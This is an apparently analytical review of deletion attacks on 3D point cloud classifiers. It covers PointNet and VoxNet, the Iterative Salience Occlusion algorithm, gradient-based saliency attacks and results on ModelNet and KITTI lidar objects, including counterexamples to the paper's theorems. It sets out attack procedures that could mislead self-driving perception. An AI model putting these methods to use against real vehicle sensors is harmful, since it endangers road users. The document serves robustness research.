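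Qi and colleagues concluded from the theorem that PointNet is robust to missing points, because removing any number of non-critical points leaves the output unchanged. Their tests seemed to support this. When they deleted half of an object's 1,024 points at random, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, or by 2.4 if they had first chosen the 1,024 points to lie far apart. In a separate comparison with half the points missing, PointNet's accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, while VoxNet's fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models* (Tsai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also attributes PointNet's robustness to missing points to the two sets.

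The theorem gives weaker support than that, because its bound is PointNet's number of features, *K* = 1,024. In an object with 1,024 points or fewer, the bound allows every point to be critical. That includes the objects in Qi and colleagues' tests and a typical KITTI car 20 metres away.

The theorem also assumes that a point's features depend on that point alone. This is true of the basic network, which Qi and colleagues used for their first missing-point test, but the full PointNet also has the two alignment networks. Each computes its matrix from all the points, with its own max pooling, so removing a point that does not affect the final pooling can still change every other point's features. Restoring the guarantee requires also counting the points critical to the alignment networks, which raises the bound to 3,072.

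### Why a small critical set cuts both ways

The actual number of critical points is well below the bound. Wicker and Kwiatkowska calculated the critical points of 1,000 ModelNet test objects and typically found about 450 to 500 among an object's 2,048 points, or roughly a quarter.

Chen, Kakillioglu and colleagues (2022), in *Why Discard if You can Recycle?*, made a similar count for objects with 1,024 points. On average, 336 of them (33%) supplied at least one value to PointNet's summary, and the number was higher for more complex shapes. The share seems to rise as objects get sparser, so it may be higher still for cars in KITTI, but neither team reports a count for lidar objects.

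A small set of critical points helps against random loss because most of the lost points are not critical. If 480 of 2,048 points are critical, deleting a random point has no effect 77% of the time.

But this cannot fully explain PointNet's good results. Randomly deleting 32 points removes seven or eight critical points on average, and the chance of removing none is about 1 in 5,000, so the theorem's guarantee almost never applies in a random test. PointNet probably does well because a deleted critical point usually has a neighbour with nearly the same features, so the pooled value drops only slightly and the class stays the same.

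An attacker who knows the critical set can delete only the points that influence the classifier's output. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that a small critical set leads directly to the success of their attack because there are fewer points to try. In their opening example, deleting 32 points changed the predicted label from person to plant.

The size of the critical set explains only part of the attacker's advantage. Removing 32 critical points would take about 137 random deletions, so an attacker who knows the set needs roughly a quarter as many. But randomly deleting half the points removes about 240 critical ones and usually leaves the class unchanged. The rest of the advantage must come from choosing among the critical points, for example by deleting those that have no close substitute or those that separate a person from a plant.

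A test by Chen and colleagues supports this. They set aside every point that had supplied a value to the summary, pooled the remaining points and classified the objects from the new summary. PointNet's accuracy was 89.64%, compared with 90.12% normally. Their description doesn't make clear whether they retrained the final layers for this test, so the result may not show how an unchanged PointNet would react. But it does show that the remaining points still contain nearly all the information needed to recognise the shape. The critical set is therefore probably better understood as a list of points an attacker might try first than as the weakness itself.

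### VoxNet, step by step

VoxNet avoids the ordering problem by giving each location a fixed place in the input. In *VoxNet* (2015), Maturana and Scherer lay a grid of 32×32×32 voxels over the object. For lidar objects, they used voxels 10 or 20 centimetres wide, so the grid was 3.2 or 6.4 metres on each side. A four-metre car does not fit into the smaller grid, but the two sizes gave almost the same results on a set of street objects scanned in Sydney. For ModelNet, they used versions of the objects already scaled to fit the grid.

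They tried three ways of filling in the voxels. The simplest, the hit grid, records only whether a voxel contains at least one point. The other two follow each laser beam from the sensor and also record which voxels it passed through, which separates empty space from space that no beam reached. In the density grid, a voxel that *a* beams hit and *b* beams passed through has the value

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2).

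All three grids performed about equally well, but they respond differently to missing points. At 20 metres, KITTI's sensor would put about five points in a 20-centimetre voxel on a surface facing it. In a hit grid, the voxel stays full until all five are gone. In a density grid, each missing point lowers the voxel's value and also removes the evidence that the space in front of it was empty.

The network then applies two layers of 3D convolution. Each layer has 32 filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. The network places a filter over part of the grid, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results, then repeats this across the grid. Some filters respond to edges and others to corners. The first layer's filters are 5×5×5 and move in steps of two voxels, producing 14×14×14 values per filter. The second layer applies 3×3×3 filters to those values and produces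 12×12×12 values per filter.

VoxNet then also uses max pooling, but only within blocks of 2×2×2 neighbouring values. This leaves 6×6×6 values for each of the 32 filters, or 6,912 in total, which form the summary *L*(*x*). A fully connected layer with 128 units and an output layer convert these values into class scores. Because VoxNet is sensitive to rotation, Maturana and Scherer combined its scores over 12 or 18 rotated copies of each object. Its accuracy on ModelNet40, averaged over the classes, was 83%, compared with 86.2% for PointNet.

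### Why influence is graded in VoxNet

For each feature, PointNet's pooling compares all the points of an object at once and keeps the value from only one. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) notes that point networks pool over a large number of candidates, such as 1,024, while image networks usually pool over small windows, such as 2×2 pixels.

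VoxNet is closer to an image network. Its filters add up the values of many voxels before any pooling, so each voxel contributes a little to many sums. Given the filter sizes, one voxel can affect up to 27 of the 216 pooling blocks, and therefore up to 864 of the 6,912 values in the summary. Emptying a voxel usually changes many of these values slightly and almost always changes at least one, which also fits VoxNet's poor results with half the points missing at random.

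By the strict definition, then, every occupied voxel is critical, so the critical set no longer helps an attacker decide where to start. To solve this, Wicker and Kwiatkowska scored each voxel by how strongly the filters respond to it and counted only the top 25% as critical. They chose 25% to match the share measured for PointNet, so the matching numbers do not mean that the two networks rely on equally few parts of an object.

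### What has replaced them by 2026

Newer classifiers are more accurate than PointNet and VoxNet. *Efficient RWKV-based Representation Learning for 3D Point Clouds* (2026) lists ModelNet40 accuracies of 93.8% for Point-MAE, a Transformer from 2022, and 94.4% for Mamba3D, which makes about half as many errors as PointNet.

The first successors, PointNet++ and DGCNN, calculate a point's features from its neighbours as well as its own position. Transformers let groups of points across the whole object influence one another's features, while Mamba and RWKV process the groups as a sequence. Researchers are still working on both approaches. *Pointy* (2026) presents a small Transformer for point clouds, and *Mantis* (2026) presents a method for adapting Mamba networks to new tasks. Kamal and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to better training and larger models rather than to new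 architectures.

Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that most point networks still ended with max pooling, as PointNet does, although KPConv used an average. In DGCNN, 45% of the points supplied a value to the final summary. In PointNet++, which first reduces the object to 256 representative points, 72% of those points did. For graph networks such as DGCNN and for Transformers, *MS-Point* (Yu and Xia, 2026) includes both the maximum and the average of each feature in the summary.

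Removing almost any point changes an average slightly, so nearly every point is critical to it, as in VoxNet. PointNet's theorem does not carry over to networks whose features depend on neighbouring points, even if they use only max pooling, because deleting a point that supplied nothing to the summary can change the features of a point that did. Counting the points that survive the final pooling therefore understates how many matter, and an attacker has to estimate how each deletion affects the whole network.

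## How the occlusion attack chooses points to delete

Wicker and Kwiatkowska wanted to find the fewest points whose deletion makes a network change its answer. For an object *x* and a network *N*, they look for the remaining points *x*′ that solve

minimise |*x*| − |*x*′| over all *x*′ ⊆ *x*, subject to *N*(*x*′) ≠ *N*(*x*).

Here |*x*| is the number of unique points in *x*, so the goal is to delete as few points as possible. The attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class.

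An object with *n* points has 2ⁿ − 1 different sets of points that could be deleted. There are about 10⁶¹⁶ such sets for a digital shape with 2,048 points, and about 10⁸⁷ for the 290 points on the rear of a car 20 metres away. These are too many to test, so the attack needs a way to decide which points to try first.

### Why the attack counts points

Most attacks on image classifiers can change any number of pixels, but each by at most a small amount ε, so a person sees the same picture.

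Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that this approach does not suit 3D data. In a voxel grid, each value is the probability that something occupies the voxel. Adding ε to every empty voxel would make all the empty space around the object seem slightly occupied, which never happens in a real scene. In a point cloud, shifting every point in its own direction could distort the shape so much that people no longer recognised it either. They therefore measure an attack by the number of changes it makes, which is known as the *l*₀ norm. An attacker could also add or move a few points under this norm, but their attack only deletes points.

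The argument about voxels is the stronger of the two. Small shifts in the points can evidently fool a network without ruining the object's shape. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) reports tests of attacks that may move every point slightly. An attack that limited each shift to the average distance between neighbouring points fooled PointNet on 77% of ModelNet40 objects. One that kept every point on the object's surface, so that the change was barely visible, succeeded on 26%.

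Deletions are worth studying for lidar because real sensors often lose returns. However, a count of deleted points treats 30 deletions scattered over a car the same as 30 in one patch, even though a lamp post can only cause deletions in one patch.

### The search, line by line

Wicker and Kwiatkowska call their algorithm Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO). Its inputs are the network, the object *x*, its class *y* and a stopping condition *g*. The network's confidence that an object belongs to class *y* is *N*ᵧ. The algorithm works as follows:

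1. Start with *x*′ equal to the full object.
2. Compute the critical set of *x*′, the points whose individual removal changes the network's summary.
3. Rank the critical points.
4. Go through them in that order. Stop if the network already gives *x*′ a class other than *y*. Otherwise, delete the next point *p* if *N*ᵧ(*x*′ \ {*p*}) ≤ *N*ᵧ(*x*′), meaning that confidence in the correct class does not rise.
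5. Go through the deleted points and put each one back if the network still gives the wrong class with it.
6. If the class has changed but *g* is not yet satisfied, go back to the full object and try another order.

The search computes the critical set once per pass, not after every deletion, so it doesn't consider points that become critical during a pass until the next one. If a pass ends without changing the class, the next pass starts from the reduced object and considers those points.

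The paper allows any ordering of points based on saliency, the influence a point has on the network, as long as no order is repeated before all the others have been used. For VoxNet, voxels can naturally be ordered by how strongly the filters respond to them, but PointNet's points are either critical or not, so that definition alone gives no order. The choice of order could matter a great deal because the attack has only a few seconds to search.

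The attack stops when it meets the attacker's goal, such as making the classifier predict any wrong class, making it predict one particular wrong class, or lowering its confidence by more than *k*. A user can also set a time limit.

Two details of the printed algorithm need correcting before anyone can run it. The main loop repeats "while" *g* holds, but *g* is supposed to be the stopping condition, so the word should be "until". As printed, a search for a misclassification would stop before deleting any points, because the full object is still classified correctly. The restart in step 6 also discards the attack that the search has just found. Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention that a slight change would make the algorithm return the best attack found within a set time, and anyone who lets it restart needs that change.

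Their example of a ModelNet car shows how many fewer deletions ISO needs than random deletion. PointNet classified the full car correctly with 94% confidence, but classified it as a sofa after ISO deleted 26 points. Random deletion took 1,905 points to produce a wrong class. VoxNet misclassified the same car after ISO deleted 56 points, compared with 1,385 for random deletion.

### A run on four points

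The four-point object from the explanation of critical points can serve as a small test. Its points have the features p1 = (5, 1, 0), p2 = (2, 4, 1), p3 = (1, 3, 6) and p4 = (4, 2, 3), and max pooling gives (5, 4, 6). Suppose the rest of the network computes

car score = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₃ − 2.5

and classifies the object as a car if the score is positive. A higher score means higher confidence. The full object scores 5 + 4 − 6 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it is a car, but only just.

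The critical points are p1, p2 and p3. Suppose the ranking puts p3 first, because removing it changes the pooled features most.

| Step | Pooled features | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full object | (5, 4, 6) | 0.5 | Car |
| Try deleting p3 | (5, 4, 3) | 3.5 | Keep p3, because the score would rise |
| Try deleting p1 | (4, 4, 6) | −0.5 | Delete p1; no longer a car |
| Try putting p1 back | (5, 4, 6) | 0.5 | Leave p1 out |

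The attack needs one deletion. Deleting p2 alone also gives −0.5, so ranking p2 ahead of p1 would have led to a different attack of the same size. Removing p3 changes the summary most, but it helps the classifier because the third feature counts against "car". The confidence check in step 4 detects this.

Putting points back made no difference here, but it matters when an early deletion proves unnecessary. If the score starts at 0.5 and the first deletion lowers it by 0.2 and the second by 1, the second would have been enough alone, so the search restores the first point.

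### Attacking without seeing inside the network

Computing the critical set as described requires the pooled features, which only a white-box attacker can access. Wicker and Kwiatkowska state a theorem that a black-box attacker can also find the critical set if all the weights in PointNet's later layers are non-zero. The attacker removes one point, checks whether the network's output changes, and puts the point back before testing the next. The proof is that removing a critical point changes the summary and therefore the output, while removing any other point changes neither.

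The second half of the proof is correct, because the later layers receive only the summary. The first half does not follow from the condition on the weights. For example, suppose a network has two features and the score *f*₁ − *f*₂, and an object has two points with feature values (3, 3) and (2, 2). Removing the first point changes the pooled features from (3, 3) to (2, 2), so that point is critical. But the score is 0 before and after the removal, so the attacker's test does not identify the point as critical, even though both weights are non-zero.

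Changes can also disappear without cancelling each other out, because PointNet's later layers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(*f*₁ − 10) outputs zero whether *f*₁ is 5 or 4.

In a real PointNet, this should rarely matter. Each of the 1,024 pooled features feeds 512 units, so a change would have to vanish in all of them or cancel almost exactly. In the KITTI tests, the white-box and black-box attacks lowered accuracy by the same amount at every level of deletion that Wicker and Kwiatkowska report.

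A bigger restriction is that the theorem applies only if the attacker can see the network's confidence values to enough decimal places to detect a small change. If the system returns only the class name, removing a single point nearly always leaves the answer unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The confidence check in step 4 would fail for the same reason.

The black-box search is also slower, because it has to run the network once for every point to find the critical set. On KITTI objects, the mean time to find an attack rose from 5.06 to 24.28 seconds for PointNet, but only from 1.16 to 1.44 seconds for VoxNet. The theorem covers only PointNet, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska do not explain how the black-box attack ranks VoxNet's voxels.

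A black-box attacker has little need to find the critical set. Each query already gives the network's confidence with one point removed, so the attacker could skip the theorem and start by deleting the points whose removal lowers that confidence most.

### Does the search always find the smallest attack?

Wicker and Kwiatkowska distinguish heuristic searches, which have no guarantees, from verification, which either finds a smallest attack or guarantees that none exists. They class ISO as verification. Their second theorem states that ISO will find the optimal attack if it runs until it has tried every order of the critical points. Their proof is that trying every order amounts to an exhaustive search, and restoring points that did not need to be deleted makes each result minimal.

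The following three-point example, which does not come from a published source, contradicts the theorem. Let the points be a = (5, 1, 0), b = (5, 0, 1) and c = (0, 0, 0), and let the car score be 2*f*₁ − *f*₂ − *f*₃ − 5.

| Points present | Pooled features | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | (5, 1, 1) | 3 | Car |
| b and c | (5, 0, 1) | 4 | Car |
| a and c | (5, 1, 0) | 4 | Car |
| c only | (0, 0, 0) | −5 | Not a car |

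The critical points are a and b. Both supply the strong first feature that identifies the car, and each also supplies a little evidence against "car". Deleting either point alone removes some of that evidence but leaves the first feature at 5, because the other point still supplies it. The score rises from 3 to 4, so the confidence rule rejects the deletion. The search tries every deletion order and finds no attack, although deleting both points lowers the score to −5.

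The proof fails at its first step because trying every order does not mean trying every deletion if a rule forbids some deletions in all orders. The rule is the same in the preprint and the CVPR version. Wicker and Kwiatkowska released code, and if it uses a different rule, their experiments may not have this problem. The proof would still fail, because the theorem concerns the algorithm in the paper.

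Dropping the confidence rule would fix this example but not the theorem. Points that tie for a maximum, such as the copies used to pad a sparse lidar object, can all be missing from the critical set. (For PointNet, the paper also gives a looser test that counts every point that reaches a maximum, and this test would include them.)

A correct version is possible for the basic PointNet if no points tie. It would recompute the critical set after every deletion, delete critical points whatever happens to the confidence, try every possible sequence of these deletions and save the smallest attack. This works because, until every point in a smallest attack has been deleted, at least one of its remaining points is critical. If none were, deleting them would leave the summary unchanged, and so the class. The attack would then have already succeeded with fewer points, so it could not be a smallest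 one.

In the second step of the proof, "minimal" can mean either that no deleted point can be restored without undoing the attack, or that no successful attack deletes fewer points. An attack can meet the first definition but not the second. Suppose the score starts at 3, deleting p or q lowers it by 2 each, deleting r lowers it by 4, and the effects add up. A search that deletes p and then q reaches −1 and stops. It can't restore either point, because that would raise the score to 1, but deleting r alone would have been enough. A search that tried every order would eventually start with r, but one that stopped after its first success with p and q would report two points instead of one.

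The search also makes only one round of restorations, so it may miss points that could be restored only after other points are back.

#### Why nobody could run the full search

Trying every deletion order is infeasible. A typical ModelNet object has about 480 critical points, which can be ordered in roughly 10¹⁰⁸⁰ ways. Even testing all 10⁶¹⁶ subsets of the object's full set of points would be quicker.

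A better algorithm probably cannot avoid the difficulty altogether. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) studied the related problem of moving or adding as few points as possible, and they describe it as NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the number of points grows.

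The deletion problem is also NP-hard, because vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem, can be reduced to it. Vertex cover is the problem of choosing as few junctions on a road map as possible so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. In the reduction, each junction has one point and one feature, which is 1 for that point and 0 for all the others. For each road between junctions *u* and *v*, the later layers compute ReLU(*f*ᵤ + *f*ᵥ − 1), which is 1 only if both points are present. The score is the sum of these values minus 0.5, so it stays positive until every road has lost the point on at least one end. The smallest successful deletion therefore gives the smallest choice of junctions, and an algorithm that quickly found the smallest deletion for every network of this type would also quickly solve vertex cover.

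In their experiments, Wicker and Kwiatkowska limited the search to two seconds per object on ModelNet10 and five on ModelNet40. With those limits, the search was a heuristic by their own definition, and the theorem would not have applied to their results even if it were true.

The attacks that ISO found are still valid, because the search runs the network on the reduced object to check that its class has changed. But a better search might have succeeded on some of the objects where ISO found no attack, so a network's true worst-case accuracy may be lower than its measured accuracy under ISO. The two-second and five-second limits probably account for more of that gap than the confidence rule does, since a real object has hundreds of critical points and usually many ways to attack it.

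### Choosing deletions by gradient

ISO has to run the network again for every deletion it considers. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) simultaneously estimates the effect of deleting each point. It uses the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes when a point moves slightly.

Deleting a point is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. Zheng and colleagues replace deletion with moving the point towards the object's centre, on the theory that a point there adds little information about the shape. To test this, they compared deleting 100 of the 1,024 points with moving the same 100 to the centre, across thousands of objects. PointNet gave both versions the same class in more than 95% of cases.

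If ℒ is the network's error on the correct class and *r* is a point's distance from the centre, moving the point inwards by a small distance δ raises the error by about −(∂ℒ/∂*r*)δ. The score they use in their experiments is

*s* = −*r*² ∂ℒ/∂*r*,

where the factor *r*² gives more weight to points far from the centre. Their attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recomputes all the scores and repeats. Recomputing matters for the same reason as with critical sets.

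When Zheng and colleagues used gradients to choose 200 points to delete, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% after 200 random deletions. They also tried several ways of choosing from the critical set. The most effective, deleting the points that supplied the most features, reduced accuracy to 58.1%. Unlike Wicker and Kwiatkowska's ISO, this method did not check the network's confidence before a deletion or put points back, so the comparison does not show that gradients would work better than ISO.

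The gradient method has a clear advantage on newer networks such as PointNet++ and DGCNN, where the simple critical set misses some important points but gradients are still available. The same 200 deletions lowered PointNet++'s accuracy to 58.5% and DGCNN's to 64.2%.

Zheng and colleagues also deleted the points with the lowest scores, and PointNet's accuracy rose from between 87% and 89% to 91.4%. Removing some points can therefore raise a real network's confidence in the correct class. Points of this kind blocked the search in the three-point example.

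The two methods also tend to pick different places on the object. Critical points are usually spread evenly along its skeleton, while the highest-scoring points form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, so the gradient attack looks more like natural occlusion. Some of its successes are also less surprising because, as Zheng and colleagues note, people would misidentify several of the reduced objects too. A lamp without its base may no longer be a fair test of a lamp classifier.

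Moving points to the centre may work less well on objects from KITTI. Zheng and colleagues place the centre at the median of the coordinates, which is usually well inside a complete digital shape. If a lidar scan of a car shows mainly the flat rear, the median lies almost on the surface, where a point still carries information about the shape.

### Moving and adding points

In the basic PointNet, deleting points can only lower the pooled features and adding points can only raise them. An attacker who can also place points can lower some features and raise others by moving a point, which deletes it from one place and adds it in another.

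Early work focused on these attacks. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) introduced attacks on PointNet that shift existing points or add new ones, including whole clusters and small objects. In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) proposed larger, connected changes, which they expect to be easier to build in the real world. One of these, "adversarial sticks", moves points onto thin rods that stick out of the surface. Another, "adversarial sinks", pulls points towards chosen places.

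Kim and colleagues come closest to the aim of Wicker and Kwiatkowska, because they minimise the number of points that change. They give each point a switch *a* that is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays, and minimise

λ₁ × (number of switches at 1) + λ₂ × *D* + *h*.

*D* is the distance between the original and altered clouds, *h* is a penalty that falls to zero once the network's answer is wrong, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. Restricting each switch to 0 or 1 makes the problem too hard to solve exactly, so the method allows any value in between, which lets it use gradients. At the end, it rounds every switch above zero up to 1. Like ISO with a time limit, it finds a small attack, but not necessarily the smallest.

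They compared it with the earlier attacks on PointNet, using ModelNet40 objects with 1,024 points:

| Attack | Points changed on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* | 967 | 85.9% |
| Adversarial sinks | 1,024 | 88.3% |
| Adversarial sticks | 210 | 83.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, moving points | 36 | 89.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, adding points | 38 | 89.0% |

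About half of the points their method chose to move were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or very close to a critical point. Since the method started from a random selection, this is good independent evidence that critical points are sensible points to target, though an attack needs only a small fraction of them.

The same comparison contains a result that could mislead. It gives choosing points from the critical set, attributed to Wicker and Kwiatkowska, a success rate of only 19%, with 50 points changed. But Kim and colleagues replaced the deletions with shifts to make the methods comparable. The figure therefore measures how well critical points work as points to move, and it says little about the original attack.

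Deletions also leave less for a defender to find than the other changes do. A shifted or added point often sits away from its neighbours, so a program can filter it out. In an earlier test on 16 easily distinguished ModelNet classes, Liu and colleagues found that such a filter cut PointNet's error rate under their strongest shifting attack from 74.2% to 16.2%. In a later paper, they group deletion attacks with small shifts and describe small shifts as easily lost in preprocessing. Deletions do not share this weakness, because a filter that only removes points cannot restore missing ones.

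## What the attack did to objects from KITTI

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained PointNet and VoxNet separately on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and their KITTI objects, for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) each time. They then drew 200 test objects for each trained network and deleted points from every object in two separate runs. In one run, ISO chose the points. In the other, a program deleted points in random order until the network misclassified the object.

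An object counts as correct at, say, 25% deletion if the network classified it correctly at the start and no deletion up to that level changed the class. These are the results for KITTI:

| Points deleted | PointNet, ISO | PointNet, random | VoxNet, ISO | VoxNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 25% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 55.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 72.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
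| 75% | 0% | 68.5% | 0% | 13.5% |
| 95% | 0% | 40.5% | 0% | 6.5% |

With 200 objects, half a percentage point is one object. PointNet classified 146 objects correctly before any points were deleted. It misclassified one of these after a quarter of the points were deleted at random, and 47 after ISO deleted a quarter. With half the points deleted, it misclassified two after random deletion and 71 after ISO. ISO had to delete between half and three quarters of the points to make PointNet misclassify the remaining 75.

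Those last 75 are the weakest evidence of a flaw in the network. The rear of a car 20 metres away has about 290 points, so deleting up to three quarters of them may leave fewer than 80, and a person might no longer recognise the shape either. The 47 early failures are stronger evidence, because at least three quarters of each object's points remained.

VoxNet had classified 143 objects correctly, and it misclassified all of them before ISO had deleted a quarter of the input. Without an attacker, it still misclassified 83 of them when half the input was deleted at random and 116 when three quarters was. Distance also removes points, and a car twice as far away has about a quarter as many. This is not equivalent to random deletion, because distance thins the points more evenly and a network can learn from distant examples. Still, a classifier this sensitive to missing points would be hard to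 rely on in ordinary traffic.

The percentages for the two networks may not measure the same thing. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's abstract gives the deletions as a share of the "occupied input space", which for VoxNet probably means occupied voxels. A voxel can hold several lidar points, so a quarter of the occupied voxels need not contain a quarter of the points.

The results also don't show which wrong class the networks chose. A planner would probably treat a car labelled "truck" much like a car. Labelling a car "other" could be more serious, since Uber's software in Tempe treated objects in its own "other" class as stationary.

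### How long the attack took

Wicker and Kwiatkowska timed each method on the KITTI objects that the networks had classified correctly at the start. The mean times per object, in seconds, were:

| Network | White-box ISO | Black-box ISO | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 5.06 | 24.28 | 3.54 |
| VoxNet | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.45 |

The white-box attack on PointNet took about five seconds and the black-box attack about 24, enough time for a lidar running at ten scans a second to complete about 50 and 240 scans. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, and by then the sensor has a different view of the object. Faster hardware would shorten the search, but an attacker at the roadside would probably have to work out the deletions in advance.

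Wicker and Kwiatkowska state no time limit for KITTI, but it can't have been the five seconds they allowed on ModelNet40, because both of PointNet's mean times are longer than that. So the search on KITTI probably had more time than the searches on digital shapes.

### The same attack on digital shapes

| Network and objects | No deletion | 25%, ISO | 25%, random | 50%, ISO | 50%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
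| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 37.5% | 72.0% |
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1% | 27.0% | 84.0% | 5.0% | 83.0% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 17.9% | 79.4% | 4.1% | 78.2% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 0% | 55.5% | 0% | 30.0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 0% | 66.9% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 0% | 60.9% | 0% | 39.1% |

Some of the general statements in the 2019 paper do not hold for PointNet on KITTI. Wicker and Kwiatkowska write that every model fell below 10% accuracy once ISO could delete half of the data, but PointNet still classified 37.5% of the KITTI objects correctly at that level. They also write that random deletion overestimates robustness by around 60%. With a quarter of the data deleted, accuracy was 55 to 71 percentage points higher under random deletion than under ISO in the other five cases, but only 23 points higher for PointNet on KITTI.

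The paper's best-known result, given in its abstract, is that the attack can reduce a network to 0% accuracy by deleting at most 6.5% of the input. That result is for VoxNet on ModelNet40, not KITTI. By coincidence, 6.5% also appears in the KITTI results, as VoxNet's accuracy after random deletion of 95% of the input.

The man that PointNet classified as a plant after the attack deleted 32 points is another ModelNet40 shape. He has 2,048 points spread over his whole body, while a KITTI pedestrian 20 metres away has about 90, all on one side. Wicker and Kwiatkowska use the example to warn about self-driving cars that misclassify pedestrians, but they report no separate result for KITTI's pedestrians, who were presumably in the class "other".

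### What 200 objects can support

A different sample of 200 objects would have given somewhat different percentages. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* independent objects, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For an accuracy of 73% on 200 objects, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so PointNet's true accuracy on objects of this kind could plausibly be between 67% and 79%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points between PointNet and VoxNet before the attack amounts to three objects, which is too few to show that either classifier is more accurate. PointNet also lost one or two objects when a quarter or half of the lidar points were removed at random, which is too few to show that the removal reduced its accuracy.

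The attack's effect is far too large to be chance. With a quarter of the points deleted, PointNet's accuracy differs by 23 percentage points between ISO and random deletion, with a margin of error of about 9 even if we treat the two runs as separate samples. Where VoxNet's measured accuracy is zero, its true accuracy is probably below 1.5%, because something that never happens in *n* trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*.

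These margins assume that the 200 objects are independent, which is doubtful because the sample may contain the same parked car from several scans. If it consisted of 100 different objects, each present twice in almost identical form, the margin on the 73% would grow to nearly 9 percentage points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also report only one trained copy of each network. A second copy, trained from a different random start, might rely on other lidar points and withstand the attack better or worse.

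### Would always answering "car" do as well?

How good an accuracy of 73% is depends on the mix of classes, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska do not give. Three possible mixes show how much:

| Mix of classes in the test | Accuracy of always answering "car" |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of car, truck and other | 33% |
| KITTI's labels | 71% |
| KITTI's labels, with vans counted as cars | 78% |

Both networks learned a good deal when the classes were equal in size. With KITTI's own class proportions, the margin of error is too wide to tell whether they beat a program that ignores its input. Both scored lower than that program when vans were counted as cars.

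The classes were probably not equal in size, because that would require about 1,670 trucks among the 5,000 objects, and the benchmark's public training labels contain only 1,094. Repeated scans of the same trucks in the raw recordings could supply more. However, keeping only dense objects favours cars over pedestrians, because a car gets several times as many points as a pedestrian at the same distance. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), which tests attacks on detectors, includes KITTI cars with as few as eleven points, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska probably would not have called easily recognisable.

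The attack results show that neither network always answered "car". A program that did so would keep its 71% accuracy however many points were deleted, but ISO changed the answer on every object that the two networks had classified correctly. That program would also have beaten PointNet's 49.5% with a quarter of the points deleted, so accuracy under attack is a poor guide when one class dominates. Accuracy averaged over the three classes, or a table of which class each object ended up in, would have settled the matter.

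Other researchers have got better results from similar networks. Zhang, Fu and Dai (2019), in *Lidar-based Object Classification with Explicit Occlusion Modeling*, also cut objects out of KITTI's boxes and trained PointNet on them, but with seven classes instead of three. They added artificial points to the input to mark the space hidden behind each measured point, so that the network could distinguish gaps in an object from parts the sensor couldn't reach. This version was 92.0% accurate overall, while always answering "car" would have scored 62.6%. Its accuracy averaged over the classes was 78.4%, so it was considerably worse on the rarer classes than on cars. Merging cars, vans and trucks into one class raised the two figures to 96.2% and 80.8%.

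They gave their network information that Wicker and Kwiatkowska's did not have, and they found that the original PointNet was less accurate on the same objects. Even so, 73% on an easier choice of three classes looks low, as does VoxNet's 71.5%. *Deep Learning on Attributed Graphs* (2019) lists a VoxNet F1 score of 73.0 on the Sydney street objects, a set of only 588 real lidar objects in 14 classes. F1 combines precision and recall, so the score is not directly comparable with accuracy, but the task was clearly harder.

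Errors in KITTI's labels explain little of this. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026), at least 11 people classified each object in KITTI's training images. The new class differed from the original label for 1,026 objects, or 2.6% of those originally labeled. At that rate, about five of the 200 test objects would have a wrong label, but PointNet misclassified 54. A more likely cause is how the data was prepared. For example, the program may have scaled cars and trucks to the same length.

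The KITTI experiment is good evidence that chosen deletions do much more damage than random ones, because both were tested on the same network and objects. It is weaker evidence of how a well-trained lidar classifier would perform under attack.

### Why PointNet held up better on KITTI

With a quarter of the points deleted, PointNet still correctly classified 68% of the KITTI objects it had originally classified correctly. The figure was 31% on ModelNet10 and 22% on ModelNet40. The gap is too large to be sampling error, and the time limits don't explain it either, since ISO probably had longer to search on KITTI. Wicker and Kwiatkowska offer no explanation, so what follows is conjecture.

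Having fewer classes may make KITTI objects harder to attack, but VoxNet had the same three classes and was no more robust on them. The possible advantage is that a KITTI car can be mistaken for only two other classes, compared with 39 for a ModelNet40 car, so an attacker may have to change more of the summary to cause an error. VoxNet was already at or near zero under ISO on the digital shapes, so any gain would have to appear under random deletion. With a quarter of the input randomly deleted, it still correctly classified 78% of the KITTI objects it had originally got right, compared with 90% on ModelNet10 and 80% on ModelNet40.

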